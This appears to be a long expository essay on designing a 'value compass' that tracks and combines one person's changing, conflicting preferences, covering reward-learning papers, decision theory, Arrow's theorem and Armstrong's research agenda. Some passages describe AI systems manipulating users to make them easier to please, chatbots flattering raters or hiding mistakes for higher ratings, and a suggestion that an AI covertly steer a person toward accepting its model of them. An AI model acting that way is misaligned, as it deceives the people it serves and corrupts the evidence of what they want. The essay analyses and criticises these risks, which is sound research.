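Something has almost certainly changed. If Ana still had a 20% chance of choosing the vegetarian dish at each meal, she would choose it eight or more times in only about one of every 13,000 sets of ten meals. But the change may be in her situation. Perhaps she spent the week with her vegetarian sister and will go back to meat on Monday. A factor of 0.9 suits someone whose changes usually last, and a factor of 1 suits someone who usually goes back to old habits. So whoever sets the factor is judging whether Ana has changed or is having an unusual week, and the meals alone can't show which is true.

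Discounting also makes the estimate noisier. With a factor of 0.9, it is about as noisy as an average of 19 meals, even though the compass has data on 60. Using a single factor for all 5,000 items would be a mistake, because broad values seem to change more slowly than tastes in lunch. The compass keeps her original choices, so it can recalculate its estimates when a different factor turns out to predict better.

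### Training on one person continually

A compass that stores Ana's preferences in a language model's weights can't simply discount a meal. It has to keep training the model. Gwern builds the guardian-angel proposal around this idea, using an old technique called dynamic evaluation, in which a model goes on learning from new text while it is in use. The system would work roughly as follows:

1. Train a language model on everything available about one person, such as emails, chat logs and past sessions.
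2. Run several versions of the model, and treat disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty.
3. When they are unsure, ask the person.
4. Train on the answer, and add it to a permanent log that can later be used to train a better model.

The usual worry about such training is catastrophic forgetting, where a model loses old abilities as it learns new material. Gwern considers this "largely solved", because large models have spare capacity and developers can mix in a little old data, which makes training perhaps 5% more expensive. Teaching a model a fact well enough that it can use it is harder. Gwern accepts that models often use facts from fine-tuning less well than the same facts in a prompt, and have particular trouble with negation. He suggests having the model write commentary, paraphrases and questions about each new record, then training on those as well.

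Even with a method for preventing forgetting, someone still has to decide what a compass should forget. The old data in Gwern's plan can be ordinary public text, which protects skills such as coding. How often the system also trains on Ana's old meals is a separate choice, with much the same effect as the discount factor.

Gwern expects the number of questions to start high and fall to a few hard ones a day, because a person who corrects a mistake also supplies the right answer, so the system need never repeat it. That works as long as the right answer stays the same. If Ana gives up meat after the compass has learned from thousands of meals, all the versions of the model may confidently predict the same wrong dish, and the system won't ask her about it. It would need to check some of its confident predictions with her as well.

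Gwern is founding a company based on the proposal. The essay reports no trial of the whole system, only plans for a first prototype in summer 2026, which would be trained on about a gigabyte of Gwern's own writing and chat logs. Few people have written that much, so this is an unusually favourable case. Dynamic evaluation would cost at least three times as much as running an unchanging model, and Gwern advises designers to aim for a system that costs over $1,000 a month.

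Gwern mostly proposes asking the person how their values should change. Any drift the system causes has to be slow enough not to matter much within one lifetime, and if the model's estimate of what is good is uncertain, the system can prompt the person again. But the person's answer is less helpful if the system has already changed what they want.

### Four reasons for the same record

Eight vegetarian dishes in ten meals could result from at least four kinds of change:

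| Kind of change | What happened to Ana | What the compass should do |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | She believed the vegetarian dishes were saltier and learned that they aren't | Follow the change, and review other preferences that relied on the mistake |
| Growth | She has come to care about how farms treat animals | Follow the change |
| Decline | She is depressed and takes the first dish on the list | Keep the earlier record and raise the matter with her |
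| Manipulation | A delivery app hides the meat dishes because the others earn it more | Keep the earlier record and stop relying on the app |

Other people can influence Ana's preferences in good ways as well as bad. Her sister may have talked her into caring about animals, and a doctor may have corrected her about salt. Schools and health campaigns change what people want on purpose. Whether the influence was good seems to depend on whether it gave her true information and left her able to judge it, which a list of meals can't show.

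Cognitive decline is probably the hardest change to handle respectfully. A person with early dementia may be content while wanting things that would have appalled them ten years ago. Keeping the compass to the old record overrides the wishes of someone who can still object, but updating it to match the new preferences discards values the person may have lived by for most of their life.

### Rewards that an AI can change

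*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* gives a mathematical form to the problem of manipulation. The standard model of an AI system that acts over time is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and one fixed reward function. The paper adds the person's cognitive state, θ, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, and the AI's actions can change θ as well as the outside world:

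next state and next θ depend on (current state, current θ, action)

A person can therefore score the same action differently at different times. If no single plan is best under every θ the person could reach, somebody has to choose which θ to use when scoring plans.

In the paper's main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob would hate to become a conspiracy theorist, so he scores the first showing at −100. But that showing converts him, and he scores each later one at +100. If the AI adds up Bob's scores as he gives them, converting him becomes worthwhile from the third showing. A related theorem covers people who can change in only one direction. If the changed person would give higher scores on average than the unchanged one ever could, an AI that plans far enough ahead will always bring about the change, however much the person dislikes it at first.

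The paper compares eight objectives that an AI could pursue instead of a single fixed reward:

| Objective | Whose scores count | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Rewards making the person easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Rewards any influence that leaves them satisfied |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Locks in old preferences, and can still cause harmful changes |
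| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the AI | Gives up on helping the person improve on that path, and can still reward influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the AI may not alter how they change | Forbids helpful influence, and often allows only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, looking one step ahead | Still permits quick tricks such as clickbait, and makes the AI less capable |
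| Privileged reward | Those of one θ that somebody has picked as correct | Somebody has to pick it, and pursuing it can still change the person |
| ParetoUD | Those of every θ the person could reach | Often allows only inaction |

Several of these resemble systems already in use. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time are close to real-time reward, because each click reflects the user's mood at that moment. Training a chatbot on people's ratings of finished responses is closer to final reward, so the chatbot can get higher ratings by flattering the rater or hiding a mistake.

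Initial reward looks safer, since the AI gains nothing by making the person easier to please. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it will keep him one, and will convert him again if he starts to doubt. Retraining doesn't necessarily help, because Bob will say he wants more of the same. Gwern's advice to ask the person has the same weakness.

An AI that keeps acting on a person's initial preferences can even change that person. In an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although it wouldn't make him happy. An AI that serves his ambition pushes him into poetry. Once he is a poet he hates it, but the AI keeps pushing because it still follows his original ambition.

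Limiting how far ahead the AI plans rules out slow manipulation and leaves less time for any manipulation to produce gains. But clickbait gets clicks immediately and loses the user's trust later, so only a system that plans further ahead can take that loss into account and avoid clickbait. YouTube explored longer planning partly for this reason.

The paper's own proposal for avoiding harm, ParetoUD, allows a plan only if it scores at least as highly as doing nothing under every θ the person could reach. It then rules out any remaining plan that could be improved under one θ without becoming worse under another. In Bob's case only inaction passes, because his two selves disagree about everything the AI could do. Ana's delegate might pass if it found her the same flight for less money, but it probably couldn't suggest a vegetarian restaurant if she might later come to dislike vegetarian food.

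The examples prove that each objective can fail, but they don't show how often it would, because they are tiny and their scores were chosen to make the point. The paper also assumes that the AI already knows every θ and how the person moves between them. This strengthens the negative result, since better knowledge of Ana wouldn't remove the disagreement between her possible selves. The mathematics also doesn't distinguish good influence from bad. If the AI were a coach that nagged Bob into running, the scores could be the same, yet many people would want the coach to continue.

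### Preferences as a path

If an AI can't avoid influencing people, its designers could try to limit how it does so. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) propose treating a person's preferences as a path through time and judging the whole path rather than each choice. Their model tracks the person's beliefs separately from the person's preferences. It also separates what the AI does from how designers present the options, so that a misleading presentation isn't counted as the AI's action.

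The system tries to improve the person's well-being, which it can only estimate, within five limits:

- **Inner coherence:** it must not set momentary wants, goals, identity and values too much against each other.
- **Reflective endorsement:** at the end, the person must not regret the path too much.
- **Bounded influence:** preferences must not move too far from where they would have gone under some comparison policy, such as no intervention.
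- **Epistemic integrity:** factual errors that shape preferences must not grow.
- **Empowerment under uncertainty:** the less sure the system is of what the person wants, the more it must keep their options open.

These limits would allow some useful influence that ParetoUD forbids. For example, a delegate could correct Ana's mistake about salt, even if a future Ana might wish it hadn't. Kanwal and Tran object that inaction always passes ParetoUD's test, so in practice ParetoUD would often recommend doing nothing. They also argue that requirements should grow with a system's influence, so a delegate Ana consults every day would need many more safeguards than her weather app.

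The current limit on influence has a flaw, because any lasting improvement would eventually break it. The limit adds up the gap between the actual and comparison paths at every step, and the total must stay within a fixed budget. Suppose Ana would have chosen vegetarian dishes 20% of the time without the delegate, but it introduces her to a restaurant she loves, which raises her share to 30%. The gap is then 0.1 every week, so a budget of 3 runs out after 30 weeks, although nothing more has changed. Kanwal and Tran describe a second rule as limiting the speed of change, but it actually caps the size of the gap at any one time.

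Reflective endorsement has the same weakness as final reward, because a person who has been successfully manipulated doesn't regret the change. The other limits are meant to prevent this, but they depend on choices that Kanwal and Tran leave open, including the comparison policy, the size of each limit and how to measure a change in preferences. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that comparing with no intervention works badly in some cases. If someone is addicted, leaving their preferences alone protects the addiction. The framework is useful as a list of what to monitor, but it has not been tested on real people, and someone still has to decide which changes count as improvements.

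### Choosing for a self who doesn't exist yet

Philosophers have also studied this question outside AI. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul argues that some decisions can't be made by the usual method of scoring each outcome and picking the best. Her best-known example is having a first child. Ana can't know beforehand what being a mother would be like for her, so she can't score it. The experience may also change what she cares about, and she would then judge the decision by different standards from the ones she used to make it.

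Ana's records can't supply the missing score, because they all come from before the change. Records from other parents might help, and a compass could find people who used to resemble her and report how they felt afterwards. Paul worries that by relying on such evidence, Ana would set aside her own view of her life, making the decision less authentically hers. This objection seems strong against a delegate that decides for her, but weaker against a report she reads before deciding.

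Richard Pettigrew spent a long time deciding whether to adopt a child, as he explains in a blog post, *Choosing for Changing Selves I*. In his book *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), he responds to Paul by proposing that a person facing such a decision should choose as if they were a group made up of their past, present and future selves. The value of an option is a weighted average of the scores those selves would give it.

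Suppose Ana now scores having a child at 4 out of 10 and staying childless at 8. Her later self would score her life at 9 if she had a child and at 7 if she didn't. With equal weights for the present and future selves, having a child gets (4 + 9) / 2 = 6.5 and staying childless gets (8 + 7) / 2 = 7.5. With a weight of 0.3 for the present and 0.7 for the future, having a child gets 7.5 and staying childless gets 7.3.

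The weights decide the outcome, as the discount factor did with the meals, and much of Pettigrew's book concerns how to set them. Unlike setting the discount factor, setting the weights means judging whose values should count. Past selves can have weights too, so a promise Ana made to herself at twenty could still matter. The method also assumes that different selves score on the same scale, but a 9 from the mother might not reflect a stronger preference than an 8 from the present Ana.

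Another problem arises if an AI can influence who Ana becomes. If future selves have a large weight, a delegate can raise the average by turning Ana into someone easily pleased. Giving no weight to selves produced by manipulation would prevent this, but only if the delegate can recognise manipulation.

### Holding to old values or following new ones

Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, examines how an AI adviser should respond when a person disowns something it has recorded about them. The adviser keeps one model of the person as they are and another of the person they want to be, and gives advice meant to bring the two closer. In Lang's example, a lapsed vegetarian is staying with a generous host who offers a meat dish. The adviser reminds the user that they hope to be a vegetarian, and the user replies that this isn't who they are.

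When what a user says conflicts with the model, the model may always have been wrong, the user may have changed, or the user may still hold the old value and be making excuses for failing to live up to it. An adviser that insists on the old value may hinder a real change, but one that accepts whatever the user says will approve every excuse. Lang calls this the Anchoring Problem.

Lang proposes that the adviser and the user work it out in conversation. "I never cared about that" suggests that the model was wrong, while "I no longer care about that" suggests a change. If the user feels guilty or feels they have betrayed themselves, that is some evidence of an excuse. If the old value now feels foreign to them, that is evidence of a real change. The adviser should ask for more explanation when a change is sudden, large and hard to account for. When the evidence is unclear, it should leave its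 models as they are and wait.

Lang draws on the philosopher Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) to explain how someone can act against a value they hold. Callard says such a person has two points of view and, on reflection, endorses only one. The other still gives them reasons, which they sometimes act on. By default, Lang would have the adviser support the view the person endorses, but the other view may be the beginning of a better one. For example, Huckleberry Finn believes it is wrong to help Jim escape from slavery but does it anyway. An adviser that supported the view he endorses would have told him to turn Jim in.

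Callard's main subject is people who are trying to acquire a value they don't yet have. Suppose Ana goes to concerts because she hopes to learn to love classical music. She is often bored, and she can't fully explain why the effort is worthwhile until she has come to love the music. Her compass would record poor ratings and early departures, and a delegate that relied on those would stop buying tickets. To help her, the compass needs to record what she is trying to become as well as what she enjoys.

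Lang's approach makes good use of Ana's account of why she changed, the one thing her behaviour doesn't provide, but it also depends heavily on that account. An adviser that keeps asking for reasons may get invented ones, and someone who has been skilfully manipulated will probably have good reasons ready. If small changes need little explanation, a person's preferences could also change a lot in small steps without the adviser ever questioning them. A limit on total influence, like the one Kanwal and Tran propose, might catch that.

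The adviser also needs a theory of what counts as a real change, and Lang argues that users can't personalise it. If Ana could revise the rule for accepting revisions, the adviser would have to use the old rule to decide whether to accept the new one. So the designers have to choose the rule for her, even though the system's purpose is to follow her values.

### Predictions that confirm themselves

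A compass's own predictions increasingly shape the records it learns from. Suppose Ana has no strong view about dinner and nine times in ten accepts whatever her delegate suggests. The compass estimates a 59% chance that she will choose the vegetarian dish, so the delegate suggests it every evening. After ten more meals, nine of them vegetarian, the estimate rises to about 79%. If the delegate had suggested meat instead, only one of the ten meals would have been vegetarian, and the estimate would have fallen to about 27%. In both cases Ana eats what the delegate suggests 90% of the time, so the delegate looks very accurate.

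At first, the loop affects only the records, and Ana would still choose as she did before if she saw the full menu. Later it may change her preferences too. Kanwal and Tran review experiments in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, especially when their original preference was weak or uncertain. A delegate is most likely to decide for Ana when she doesn't much care, which is also when its suggestions can most easily shape her preferences.

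The evidence from real systems is suggestive but indirect. Kanwal and Tran cite research which found that recommender systems make people's consumption more alike over time and narrow what they see and choose, without making them more satisfied. This supports the first stage of the loop, but it doesn't show that people's tastes had narrowed, because they may have been picking from what they were shown. Kanwal and Tran also cite an experiment in which people who gave up Facebook before the 2018 American election followed the news less, became less polarised and reported greater well-being. This is better evidence that a platform can change people, but the experiment tested Facebook as a whole, not its predictions about each user.

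Just reading a prediction can also change a person. Lang warns that people tend to defer to machines, perhaps even about their own values, and that a false description of those values could then become true. The experiments with swapped photographs suggest that people can come to prefer what they wrongly believe they chose. Lang expects the risk to be greatest for people who are isolated, easily impressed or constantly consulting the system, and recommends that advisers influence users as little as possible unless they ask for more.

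Ana's compass can break part of the loop by recording which options she saw and whether the delegate had suggested one. It could also let her choose from the full menu at one meal in ten and estimate her taste from those meals alone. It would then need 100 meals to collect ten free choices, so it would be slow to detect a real change. Even the free choices could be influenced by the delegate's suggestions she ate at the other nine meals. The precaution is easier when the compass asks Ana a question directly, because it can show her the prediction after she answers.

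## Combining one person's conflicting preferences

Even an accurate, up-to-date record of Ana's preferences may not tell a delegate what to do, because her preferences can conflict. Suppose she has three job offers and ranks them by pay, interest and nearness to home:

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | A | B | C |
| Interest | B | C | A |
| Nearness | C | A | B |

A simple rule is to prefer whichever of two jobs does better on most criteria. Under this rule, A beats B (on pay and nearness), B beats C (on pay and interest), and C beats A (on interest and nearness), so whichever job Ana takes, another one beats it.

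Rubinstein and Segal (2012), in *On the likelihood of cyclic comparisons*, warn that circular comparisons leave people unable to decide when they face more than two options. A delegate might hide this problem by comparing two of the jobs and then comparing the winner with the third. The job it left until last would always win, so Ana would get a clear recommendation that depended only on the order of the comparisons.

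The three rankings can combine in 216 ways, 12 of which form a circle. If the rankings were unrelated, the chance of a circle would be one in 18, and it would rise with the number of jobs.

### Circles in real choices

The mathematician Kenneth May looked for such circles in an experiment he reported in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* (May, 1954). *Early Experiments in Consumer Demand Theory* (Moscati, 2004) describes how May asked 62 students to choose between imaginary marriage partners, two at a time. The partners differed in intelligence, beauty and wealth, and their rankings on these traits had the same pattern as those of Ana's jobs. Seventeen students (27%) chose in a circle.

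All 17 circles ran in the direction expected if students chose by a majority of criteria. Random answers would also have produced circles a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible sets of three answers are circular, but those circles would have run in both directions. May concluded that in many economic situations no utility function could represent people's preferences, even approximately.

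The sociologist Arnold Rose, whose 1957 study Moscati also describes, thought that most circles were mistakes. He asked 74 students to pick the more serious crime from every possible pair in a list of 13, and repeated the test two months later. All but three students made circles, but over 90% of the circles from the first round did not recur. The rest involved crimes the students had rated about equally serious. Rose blamed carelessness and the rule that students had to pick one crime from every pair.

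May had not allowed ties either, and some economists attributed his result to that. But the ban on ties could explain the direction of his circles only if indifferent students chose the option that was better on most criteria. The two studies are compatible, because Rose asked about one thing, seriousness, while May gave students three conflicting criteria. Ana's choice of job is more like May's test.

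Circles can also appear when there seems to be only one criterion. Suppose lottery A pays €2, €4 or €9 with equal chances, B pays €1, €6 or €8, and C pays €3, €5 or €7. All three pay €5 on average. But A pays more than B in five of the nine possible pairs of results, B pays more than C in five, and C pays more than A in five. Someone who always picked the lottery more likely to pay more would choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed lotteries to exploit this effect. They found that circles could be the most common pattern of choice, even after they allowed for random variation between consistent rankings. So circular preferences may be common for carefully chosen gambles even if they are uncommon for most simple ones.

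### Arrow's theorem within one person

Perhaps a better rule than the majority of criteria would avoid circles. In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that any such rule has a serious drawback. His theorem concerns voters, but it also applies to criteria if each criterion supplies a ranking. Five conditions seem reasonable for a method that combines rankings:

- It works whatever the rankings are.
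- It produces a complete ranking without circles.
- If one option is better than another on every criterion, it also ranks higher overall.
- The order of two options in the result depends only on how each criterion ranks those two.
- No single criterion settles every comparison by itself.

Arrow proved that when there are three or more options, no method meets all five conditions. Majority rule breaks the second condition, and a method that always follows pay breaks the last.

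Awarding points for each place breaks the fourth condition, which economists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Suppose Ana ranks the jobs by five criteria. The order is A, B, C on three of them and B, C, A on the other two. With two points for first place and one for second, B gets 7 points, A gets 6 and C gets 2. Then Ana learns something bad about C, and the last two rankings change to B, A, C. A now gets 8 points and B gets 7, so A moves ahead of B even though nothing about either job has changed.

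Using more information than rankings contain avoids this problem. If A pays €10,000 more than B and is five minutes further away, Ana may want A. If it pays €100 more and is an hour further away, she may want B. The rankings are the same in both cases, so Arrow's fourth condition requires the same result. A compass that adds up scores breaks this condition, because its result depends on how much better one job is than another. But as long as the scale stays fixed, a third job can't change the order of the first two.

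Some economists think Arrow should never have imposed the condition. *Individual and Social Welfare* (2022) calls it an unfortunate idea and traces it to logical positivism, a philosophical movement that accepted only testable claims. Peniwati (1996), in *The Analytic Hierarchy Process*, argues that groups can escape Arrow's result if their members judge consistently enough how much better one option is than another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* reports the view that it is unreasonable to require a method to meet all of Arrow's conditions. A common scale seems easier to justify for one person's criteria than for different people's utilities, because Ana can say how much pay she would give up for a shorter journey.

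Without a common scale, the problem is hard to avoid. *Intradimensional single-peakedness and the multidimensional Arrow problem* extends Arrow's theorem to groups that judge options on several dimensions, and proves that any method meeting similar conditions makes one dimension dominant, even if people's preferences within each dimension follow a simple pattern. *Plural identities and preference formation* finds that one part of a person's identity can still dictate the result even when the person's values leave some options unranked.

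The way a compass groups its comparisons can change the result even when there are only two options. Nurmi's *Making sense of intransitivity, incompleteness and discontinuity of preferences* describes a voter who compares two candidates on three issues, using the same five criteria for each issue, such as experience and negotiating skill. Three of the five criteria each favour candidate X on two of the three issues, so a majority of criteria favours X. But on every issue, three of the five criteria favour Y. Nurmi concludes that the voter has no preference between the candidates. That seems too hasty, since Y wins nine of the 15 comparisons. Still, a compass that first summarised each area of Ana's life and then combined the summaries could reach a different result from one that used the original comparisons.

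### How the scale can decide the result

Adding up scores requires a common scale, and somebody has to choose it. Suppose the compass has scored four other jobs for Ana's career and her family life:

| Job | Career | Family |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0.05 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 0 |

One common method stretches each criterion so that its worst option gets 0 and its best gets 1. These scores already run from 0 to 1, so the compass only has to add them. Another method divides the scores on each criterion by their standard deviation, which measures how far they typically lie from their average. It is about 0.43 for career and 0.5 for family. The two methods choose different jobs:

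| Job | Total, 0 to 1 scale | Total, divided by standard deviation | Same method, without job D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | **1.00** | **2.35** | **2.17** |
| B | **1.05** | **2.12** | **2.23** |
| C | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.12 |
| D | 0 | 0 | |

B wins on the 0 to 1 scale, but A wins when the compass divides scores by their standard deviation. Career scores have the smaller standard deviation because three of the four jobs score at or near 0, so dividing by it increases career scores more than family scores.

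The last column shows a more worrying problem. Ana would never take D, the worst job on both criteria, but removing it changes the standard deviations and puts B ahead of A. The other method has the same problem. Suppose a fifth job scores 0 for career and −1 for family. Rescaling the family scores to run from 0 to 1 again raises A's family score from 0 to 0.5, and A beats B by 1.5 to 1.05. So Arrow's problem with irrelevant options returns if the compass sets its scale from the available options.

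Each method is a choice of weights. A beats B if a point of career counts for more than about 1.05 points of family (1 / 0.95). The 0 to 1 scale counts them equally, and dividing by the standard deviation counts career 1.17 times as much, but Ana chose neither weighting. A safer method is to describe two fixed points on each criterion, such as a dead-end job and her dream job, and ask how much the difference matters to her. The scale then stays the same when offers are added or withdrawn, although the result still depends on her answer when the totals are this close.

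### Armstrong's plan for a single utility function

Stuart Armstrong's research agenda of 2019 is one of the most detailed plans for combining everything a person wants into one utility function. He aims for an adequate result rather than an elegant one, because a search for elegance might discard real preferences. The process has six main steps:

1. **Find partial preferences.** These are comparisons in a person's own mental models, which change one thing and keep the rest the same, such as "I'd rather not walk down that alley, in case someone mugs me". The system also records how strong each one is.
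2. **Fill the gaps with one-step hypotheticals.** The system estimates how the person would react to a short question about something that isn't on their mind.
3. **Generalise.** It groups similar preferences and extends them to new cases. Fear of a mugging might become a dislike of violence and theft in general.
4. **Normalise and weight.** It puts the preferences on a common scale and gives stronger ones more weight. It gives less weight to those about extreme situations, where people's usual concepts may fail.
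5. **Add them up.** Compromises should emerge from the total. Armstrong's example is an altruist with murderous tendencies, who could do charity work and play violent computer games.
6. **Apply meta-preferences.** These are preferences about one's own preferences, and they raise or lower the weights of the others.

The first step is meant to avoid the limit that Armstrong and Mindermann identified, which is that behaviour alone can't reveal preferences. Mental models are part of how a person thinks, so they contain information that behaviour doesn't. Armstrong accepts that designers have to assume the models' contents can be treated as preferences.

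Hypothetical questions can create the preferences they are supposed to reveal, so Armstrong limits them in *One-step hypothetical preferences*. Each question must be short and the first such intervention in a limited period, perhaps a week. The method uses the judgement the question would bring to mind, so the person doesn't have to answer. Nobody could ask all these questions in practice, so the system would have to predict the person's reactions.

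Meta-preferences could help resolve Ana's conflict over late-night crisps. Suppose her craving has a weight of 6 and her wish for an early night has a weight of 5, but she also wishes she didn't crave crisps. The early night wins if this meta-preference cuts the craving's weight by a third, to 4, but the crisps still win if it cuts the weight by only a tenth, to 5.4. In Armstrong's agenda, a weak meta-preference doesn't have to override a strong ordinary one. *Learning (meta-)preferences* describes a simpler model in which higher-level preferences always win, but notes that this could go too far. For example, a wish to stop procrastinating might also suppress someone's imagination.

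*Learning (meta-)preferences* also gives an example of why meta-preferences may need exceptions. In a well-known joke, the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser orders apple pie instead of blueberry. When the waitress tells him that there is also cherry, he switches to blueberry. Most people would want to avoid letting an option they don't choose change which of the others they pick. But someone who takes the second-largest slice of cake, so as not to seem greedy, does the same, because they would take a smaller slice if the largest were removed. A person could reasonably want a general rule against such choices, with an exception for politeness.

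Each meta-preference can apply only to preferences at lower levels, which prevents loops. Armstrong leaves some self-referring cases unsolved, such as a simple meta-preference for penalising all simple meta-preferences.

### The critics' questions

One reader of the agenda was not convinced that the result should be a utility function. Armstrong also asks why it should be one when people's preferences are so unlike utility functions. In a podcast from the Future of Life Institute, he answers that he wants something stable. He expects people who can modify their own minds to move towards utility functions anyway, because without one they would lose value for nothing. This answer depends on money-pump arguments, which have weaknesses.

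Philosophers often suggest that a person should instead revise their preferences and principles until they all agree, a state called reflective equilibrium. Armstrong objects in the podcast that very simple preferences reach this state most easily, and that someone who no longer cared about anything would be perfectly consistent. Armstrong would rather keep a messy set of preferences than lose valuable ones to make the set consistent.

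One reader doubted that machine learning could generalise partial preferences as the third step requires. A person may value positive conscious experiences, but nobody knows how to tell whether an arbitrary physical system has any. Armstrong replied that this problem belongs to an earlier stage, where the system works out what the person's concepts refer to, and agreed that machine learning could not yet solve it. In the podcast, he says contradictions are relatively easy to deal with, and the hard cases are those where people have no preference yet. For instance, a voter may have firm views about both tyranny and democracy, but none about an elected leader who starts to act like a dictator.

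*Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* argues that the plan has too many hand-designed parts. Researchers once built image-recognition systems this way, but large models that learned from data replaced those systems. The critic also distrusts what people say about how to combine their preferences, because some of it would be disastrous if a machine followed it. Adding meta-levels would then make the result worse. Armstrong's main protection is that the system uses all of a person's preferences, including strong ones against disasters. If other preferences combined to recommend killing everyone, a strong preference against that should outweigh them. This seems plausible for extreme outcomes, but it would not settle whether Ana should take job A or job B.

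Another reader pointed out that once designers have chosen a method of synthesis, there are no "actual preferences" left to check it against. Armstrong agreed, and said this was partly why he writes of constructing the utility function rather than learning it. Ana could still reject the result, and Armstrong expects people to do so almost automatically when a machine tells them what they really want. He suggests involving them in the construction. More troublingly, he suggests that if the utility function is fairly safe, the AI might subtly manipulate the person towards accepting it. A reader replied that people who discovered this would trust the system less. This objection seems decisive for a value compass, because Ana's agreement would no longer be evidence that the compass had got her preferences right.

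### When neither option is better

Armstrong's plan gives every outcome a number, so for any two options, either one is better or they are equally good. Some philosophers think many real choices are not like this. Suppose Ana can work at a museum or a hospital and, after careful thought, prefers neither job. The museum then offers €500 more a year. She prefers the new museum offer to the old one, but still doesn't prefer it to the hospital job. If the two jobs had been equally good, the raise would have made her prefer the museum, so neither job was better and they weren't equal either. This is the small-improvement argument for incomplete preferences.

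In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz calls such options incommensurable. He also argues that refusing to compare some things is part of valuing them. Many people would not consider how much money they would take to give up a friend, and someone who named a price might not understand what friendship is. If Ana had to tell a compass how many euros her friendship with Marta was worth, she might type in a number just to reach the next question, and the compass would record a precise trade-off that she rejects.

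Ruth Chang, in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), argues that such options can still be comparable. She compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative, and they aren't equal, because a slightly more creative Mozart still wouldn't clearly beat Michelangelo. But Mozart is clearly more creative than a very bad painter, and a series of small improvements could lead from that painter to Michelangelo. Chang finds it implausible that any one of these improvements could make a painter incomparable with Mozart, so she concludes that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable. She calls their relation parity, a fourth possibility besides better, worse and equal.

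John Broome offers a rival explanation, that "better than" is vague. It may be unclear whether the museum job is better, just as it may be unclear whether a man with thinning hair is bald. Ana may also not know enough about the jobs. A compass can test this by giving her more information. If a day at each workplace settles the question, she lacked information. If she learns all she can and still has no preference, parity or vagueness is more likely, though her answers probably can't show which.

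The compass can also measure the gap by how much the museum would have to add to its offer before she preferred it. If the museum would have to add €4,000, and so would the hospital, there is a wide range of offers in which she prefers neither job. A single score for each job can't represent this range, so each job needs a lower and an upper score.

Experiments that let people decline to rank options suggest that such gaps in preferences are real but fairly rare. In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences* (2022), Kirby Nielsen and Luca Rigotti let participants leave pairs of gambles unranked and based payments on the preferences they estimated from the answers. About 40% of participants left some pairs unranked, but did so infrequently. When participants had to choose, their answers were less consistent. A compass that always requires an answer may therefore turn some gaps into apparent contradictions.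 The gambles were for money, and people may have more gaps when they compare careers or charities.

### Money pumps

The best-known argument against circles and gaps is that other people can exploit them. Suppose Ana has accepted job A from the first table, and her delegate will pay €10 to switch to any job that beats her current one on most criteria. It switches from A to C, then from C to B, then from B back to A, paying €10 each time. Ana now has her original job and is €30 poorer. Philosophers call such a sequence a money pump.

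A delegate that knew all three offers in advance could avoid this. It would work backwards from the last one:

1. If it held B, it would pay to switch to A.
2. So moving from C to B really means ending up with A. It prefers C to A, so it would refuse.
3. Moving from A to C therefore means keeping C, so it would accept the first offer and stop.

Ana pays €10 and gets a job she prefers to her original one, at least when she compares only those two. Philosophers have devised more elaborate money pumps that work even against a person who plans ahead. A delegate also won't always know what offers are coming.

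Gaps cause a similar problem. Suppose Ana has the museum job with the extra €500. She has no preference between that and the hospital job, so she may reasonably switch to the hospital. She also has no preference between the hospital job and the original museum job, so she may reasonably switch again. She now has the museum job without the €500, which is worse than where she started. Unlike a circle, a gap allows these switches without giving her a reason to make them, so she could have refused either one.

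She can avoid the loss if she remembers what she has turned down. The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2023) proposes a rule against choosing any option worse than one you previously gave up. After giving up the better museum job, Ana can keep the hospital job but can't take the original museum job. The rule would also stop the circle after the first switch, because B is worse than A, which she has already given up.

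Johan Gustafsson rejects such replies in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). He thinks a rational choice should depend only on the options still available, and a job that Ana can no longer have isn't one of them. This is a serious objection to an account of perfect rationality. It has less force against a delegate, which only has to protect Ana from losses and can easily keep a log of the offers it has turned down. All the programs that act for her would have to share that log, or someone could exploit her by trading with one and then another. The log would also need dates, because Ana may come to want something she once had good reason to give up.

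Money pumps are therefore a good reason to find and correct circular preferences in a compass, but a weak reason to invent a preference where Ana has none. A complete ranking can also harm her, if she takes the wrong job because of a weight she never chose.

### What a compass can do with a conflict

A compass has at least four ways to deal with a conflict. Applied to the four jobs scored for career and family, they give different results:

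| Method | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One total | A or B, depending on the weights | Small changes in the scale can decide the result |
| Fixed priorities | B if family comes first, A if career does | Any gain on the first criterion outweighs everything below it |
| A set of acceptable options | A and B | Often leaves too many options |
| Return the choice to Ana | Whichever she picks | Takes her time, and she may make up an answer |

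A total works best for frequent, low-stakes choices with familiar trade-offs, such as groceries or train times. If two trains have almost the same total, Ana loses little when the delegate picks the wrong one. But the compass should still check whether other plausible weights would change the result. If they would, it should treat the choice as undecided.

Fixed priorities avoid the need for a common scale, and *Intradimensional single-peakedness and the multidimensional Arrow problem* proposes them as a way to cope with Arrow's result. They suit requirements that Ana would never trade away, such as avoiding nuts, but they are too rigid for most values. If nearness always came before pay, she would have to accept a job that paid half as much because it was a minute closer to home.

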